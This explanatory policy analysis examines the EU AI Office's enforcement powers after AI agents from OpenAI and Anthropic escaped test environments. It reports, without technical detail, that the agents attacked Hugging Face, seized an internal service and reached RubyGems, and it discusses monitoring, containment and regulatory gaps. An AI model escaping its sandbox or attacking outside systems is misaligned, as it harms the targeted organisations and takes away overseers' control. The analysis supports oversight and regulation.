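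Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep models off the European market. He has better grounds for doubting how much a restriction would achieve if people could still get the model online. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage.

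The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or giving misleading answers, ignoring an order, or refusing access for an evaluation. Some reports give a higher figure, such as the 7% in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but that is the maximum for the whole Act and applies to banned practices.

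In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a large fine. The highest possible fine, three per cent of annual turnover, equals about eleven days' sales. If a developer earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe, a European sales ban of more than about 44 days would cost it more turnover than that fine.

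The AI Office has also opened channels for people who suspect a violation. Engineers and contractors can report a developer anonymously. This could be valuable, since OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the July attack. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. But the general complaints tool does not cover model developers' duties, so an organisation hacked by an AI agent cannot use it to allege a breach of Article 55.

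### Who will do the testing

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. In June, Pisonero Hernández had reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission announced 38 more staff for the office at the end of July, but an AFP report from the autumn gives a total of only about 125 (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). The figures probably count different groups, but the office seems to have far fewer than the 100 safety staff that the lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted.

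The Commission sent its security questions to about ten companies, so a unit of 36 people has three or four for each company. One serious case, such as the Hugging Face attack, could occupy all of them.

The office also pays outside specialists. A group led by the consultancy Capgemini has the contract to evaluate cyber offence, and a separate contract covers loss of control. Hiring contractors is a sensible answer to the staff shortage, but few firms know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those have worked for the developers. When the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract they have had with its developer in the previous 12 months.

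Even a well-staffed office could struggle to get access to models. AFP reports that the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export controls, and that an EU official admitted the same could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but a fine is little help if the company's own government has forbidden it to cooperate.

The office also competes with ordinary network defence for money. An AI-assisted attack disrupted some of the Commission's services in the autumn, which gave officials an immediate reason to spend on their own systems. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability before a model's release may prevent many such attacks, but nobody can point to prevented attacks in a budget discussion.

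Politics may limit enforcement more than staffing does. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes a letter in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. But President Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital platforms. Most of the developers the Commission would investigate are also American.

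### From general questions to a planned investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen later said, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about security and that about twenty companies had received questions about copyright and training data.

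On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel, the independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. The Commission lists the subjects as loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and models that improve themselves. Five days later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, summarises the Euronews report and adds that the AI Office had formally requested information because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

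In November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office had sent both companies more questions on Friday 6 November, this time about the incidents themselves. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, the companies had been filing incident reports, but she still lacked an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

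Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. Its unnamed sources said the Commission asked about the incidents in October, not November. Virkkunen's date for the latest questions is probably right, because she spoke on the record within days of the event. The sources may have meant an earlier exchange. *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology blog KultureGeek, reports two requests to each company, which fits that explanation, and says the Commission received the replies on 24 November. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the answers.

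"Investigating" therefore meant something fairly limited in these months. The Commission can ask questions and test models without opening proceedings. It needs to open them only if it may want to impose a fine, and it must then send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

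The questions cover both of the concerns in this debate:

| What the Commission asked | When | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| How do you protect your models from security threats? | August | Security |
| Do your models run in environments they cannot break out of? | August | Both |
| How do outside experts test your models? | August | Both |
| How do you monitor your models once they are on the market? | August | Both |
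| How many incidents have you had, and which happened in Europe? | November | Loss of control |
| Which models behaved unexpectedly? | November | Loss of control |

Most of the August list was about security engineering, while the November questions were about what the models did without being told to. The Commission began with matters that a company can document and turned to the models' behaviour once it had specific incidents to ask about.

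Virkkunen's statements were similarly mixed. In August she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that people losing control of AI was the most serious security threat from the technology, according to Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkması ciddi güvenlik riski oluşturuyor*. In October, TVN24 reported, she said that current risks were mainly about cybersecurity and that biological weapons could be a problem later. The two statements are compatible, since the most serious threat need not be the most immediate. She did not say which risk should get the most staff.

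### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has sold?

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Whether the Commission can act on the agents' behaviour depends on how the Act treats work done before a model is sold.

The Act's text gives developers grounds to argue that it does not cover models they have not yet released. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Gianmarco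 Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around the moment of sale. He says experts disagree on how far the office can act against a model that its developer is still testing.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI was not trying out a product on Hugging Face, so their accidental escape does not fit this definition well.

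The Commission says it can act anyway, and has given three different reasons.

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice also expects signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before sale, and Article 55 mentions risks from development. The argument that duties begin before sale works well for a model that the developer eventually sells, because the company must have its risk assessment ready at launch and cannot do all the work on the last day. It works less well for a model that never goes on sale, which the definition seems to exclude. The Code and the Commission's guidelines cannot change that, because only legislators can extend the Act.

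The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, might count as placing it on the market. One of the Act's recitals gives this some support. It exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that relies on a research model to build its commercial products might fail the first condition, and one whose agent reads a stranger's database might fail the second. But a recital cannot override an article, and running a security test is very different from selling a product. The Commission intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty".

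Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave AFP a third reason, saying the Commission could act as early as the testing phase if a developer lost control of a model and this had consequences for the EU's internal market. That helps explain why the Commission asked which incidents had happened in Europe. MLex reports that one OpenAI incident involved a German website. But a duty that begins when an agent escapes comes too late to make anyone prepare for the escape, which would be a serious defect in a precautionary rule.

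The Commission may not need these arguments for part of the case. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of OpenAI's agents, was already on sale, and only one of the three Anthropic models was an unreleased research model. An exemption for work done before a model reaches the market does not obviously cover tests done afterward. The Commission could ask whether the risk assessments for the released models had considered an escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar idea, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

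The Commission would still have to prove such a failure. A company can assess a risk carefully and still be unlucky, so a break-in alone does not show that it broke the law. OpenAI would find that defence difficult, because it restarted its tests two days after its agents had taken control of an internal service. Anthropic could say that it had been wrong about a contractor's internet connection, though the Commission might reply that Anthropic should have checked it.

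Timing is another problem for the Commission. The main incidents happened before 2 August 2026. The companies' duties already applied then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the companies could argue that a fine for their earlier conduct would be retroactive. A fine for what they did afterwards would be easier to defend. According to KultureGeek, the Commission wants to know how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. A company that had learned what its agents could do and still left its assessment unchanged would be easier to fine.

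The dispute also affects the duty to report incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. As an example of what the Commission could miss, Soares cites an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report this, although Soares writes that the Act required it to. Under a broad research exemption, OpenAI would have had no such duty, and regulators would have lost an early warning two months before the larger attack.

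Although the Act's wording favours the companies on a model they never sell, the Commission has the better argument about the purpose of the rules, because the duties on systemic risk would make little sense if a developer could avoid them by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good reason to want the Act to cover such agents, but a court could agree with him and still conclude that legislators have to change the text.

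The Commission's strongest sanction, taking a model off the market, would also have no effect on a research model that was never on the market. The Commission would have to rely on fines or on orders to reduce the risk, and it can give those orders only if the Act applies. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin makes a related point that even when a model is on sale, a company can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another.

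If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case without a ruling. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. OpenAI might, for instance, promise to keep its new monitoring in place and suspend any model that attacks an outside system. A settlement would make Europeans safer sooner than years in court would, but without a ruling, the next developer could raise the same objection about the exemption.

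### Proposals for closing the gap

The most direct remedy is to amend the exemption. Lagodinsky believes the Act should be enough, but told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover an escaped agent. He thinks the danger begins when the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, have warned that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this. Benifei has also said that the AI Office already has strong powers, but the powers he described to Soares concern models on the EU market.

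An amendment could keep the exemption for AI research and require only the developers of the most capable models to contain those models during tests, monitor them and report escapes. Such a rule would affect few companies, which would help it pass the proportionality test. Passing it need not take years, because the Digital Omnibus became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it. The bigger risk is that a government that thinks the Act is already too strict could use the negotiation to weaken Article 55.

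Pandit would start with the commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic already made by signing the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He told Soares that regulators should say which safeguards they may require, including a restriction on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such a restriction is an ordinary security measure that would also protect against loss of control. It could have prevented the Anthropic incidents but would have helped less at OpenAI, whose agents escaped from an isolated environment.

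Hungary has proposed placing permanent EU teams inside the laboratories. The Commission can already demand the same access as a developer's employees, but only for a particular evaluation, and it must first know that there is something to evaluate. A permanent team might have asked about the strange network traffic at OpenAI in June. However, permanent teams would need many more specialists than the AI Office has, and their members may become reluctant to criticise the engineers they work beside. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators voluntarily, which could show how well the idea works before legislators make it compulsory.

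On 16 November the Commission's chief scientific advisers and the European Group on Ethics issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough, and recommend fully enforcing the existing law while letting it develop with the technology. Lower-risk uses could move faster, but "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments" would need stronger testing and human oversight. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate models independently of the companies that build them, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents.

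The advisers call both safety and security prerequisites and do not rank them. Their concern with what is difficult to reverse comes from the precautionary tradition, and reversibility is more practical for regulators to assess than the probability of extinction. An official can ask whether a company could undo a deployment within a day, even if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But these stronger requirements apply to deployments, and OpenAI had not deployed its research model. Stronger testing would not have helped either unless the tests themselves were safer.

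Liability rules would instead make developers pay for the harm they cause. The EU shelved a plan for such rules on AI, which Benifei and his three colleagues count among the Act's "legislative gaps". Pandit told AFP that if a developer sells a model that then hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap, because it compensates individuals but not companies such as Hugging Face. Gori adds that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say that it never wanted the accident, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent one.

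Better liability rules would suit the kind of damage seen in July. Hugging Face could calculate the cost of rebuilding its servers and replacing its credentials, and a developer that expected to pay that cost would have a reason to isolate its agents properly. If legislators based liability on the harm rather than the sale, the victim would not have to show that the model was on the market. But compensation requires a court, a victim who can sue and a company that can pay, so liability gives the least protection against the irreversible harms that most concern supporters of precaution.
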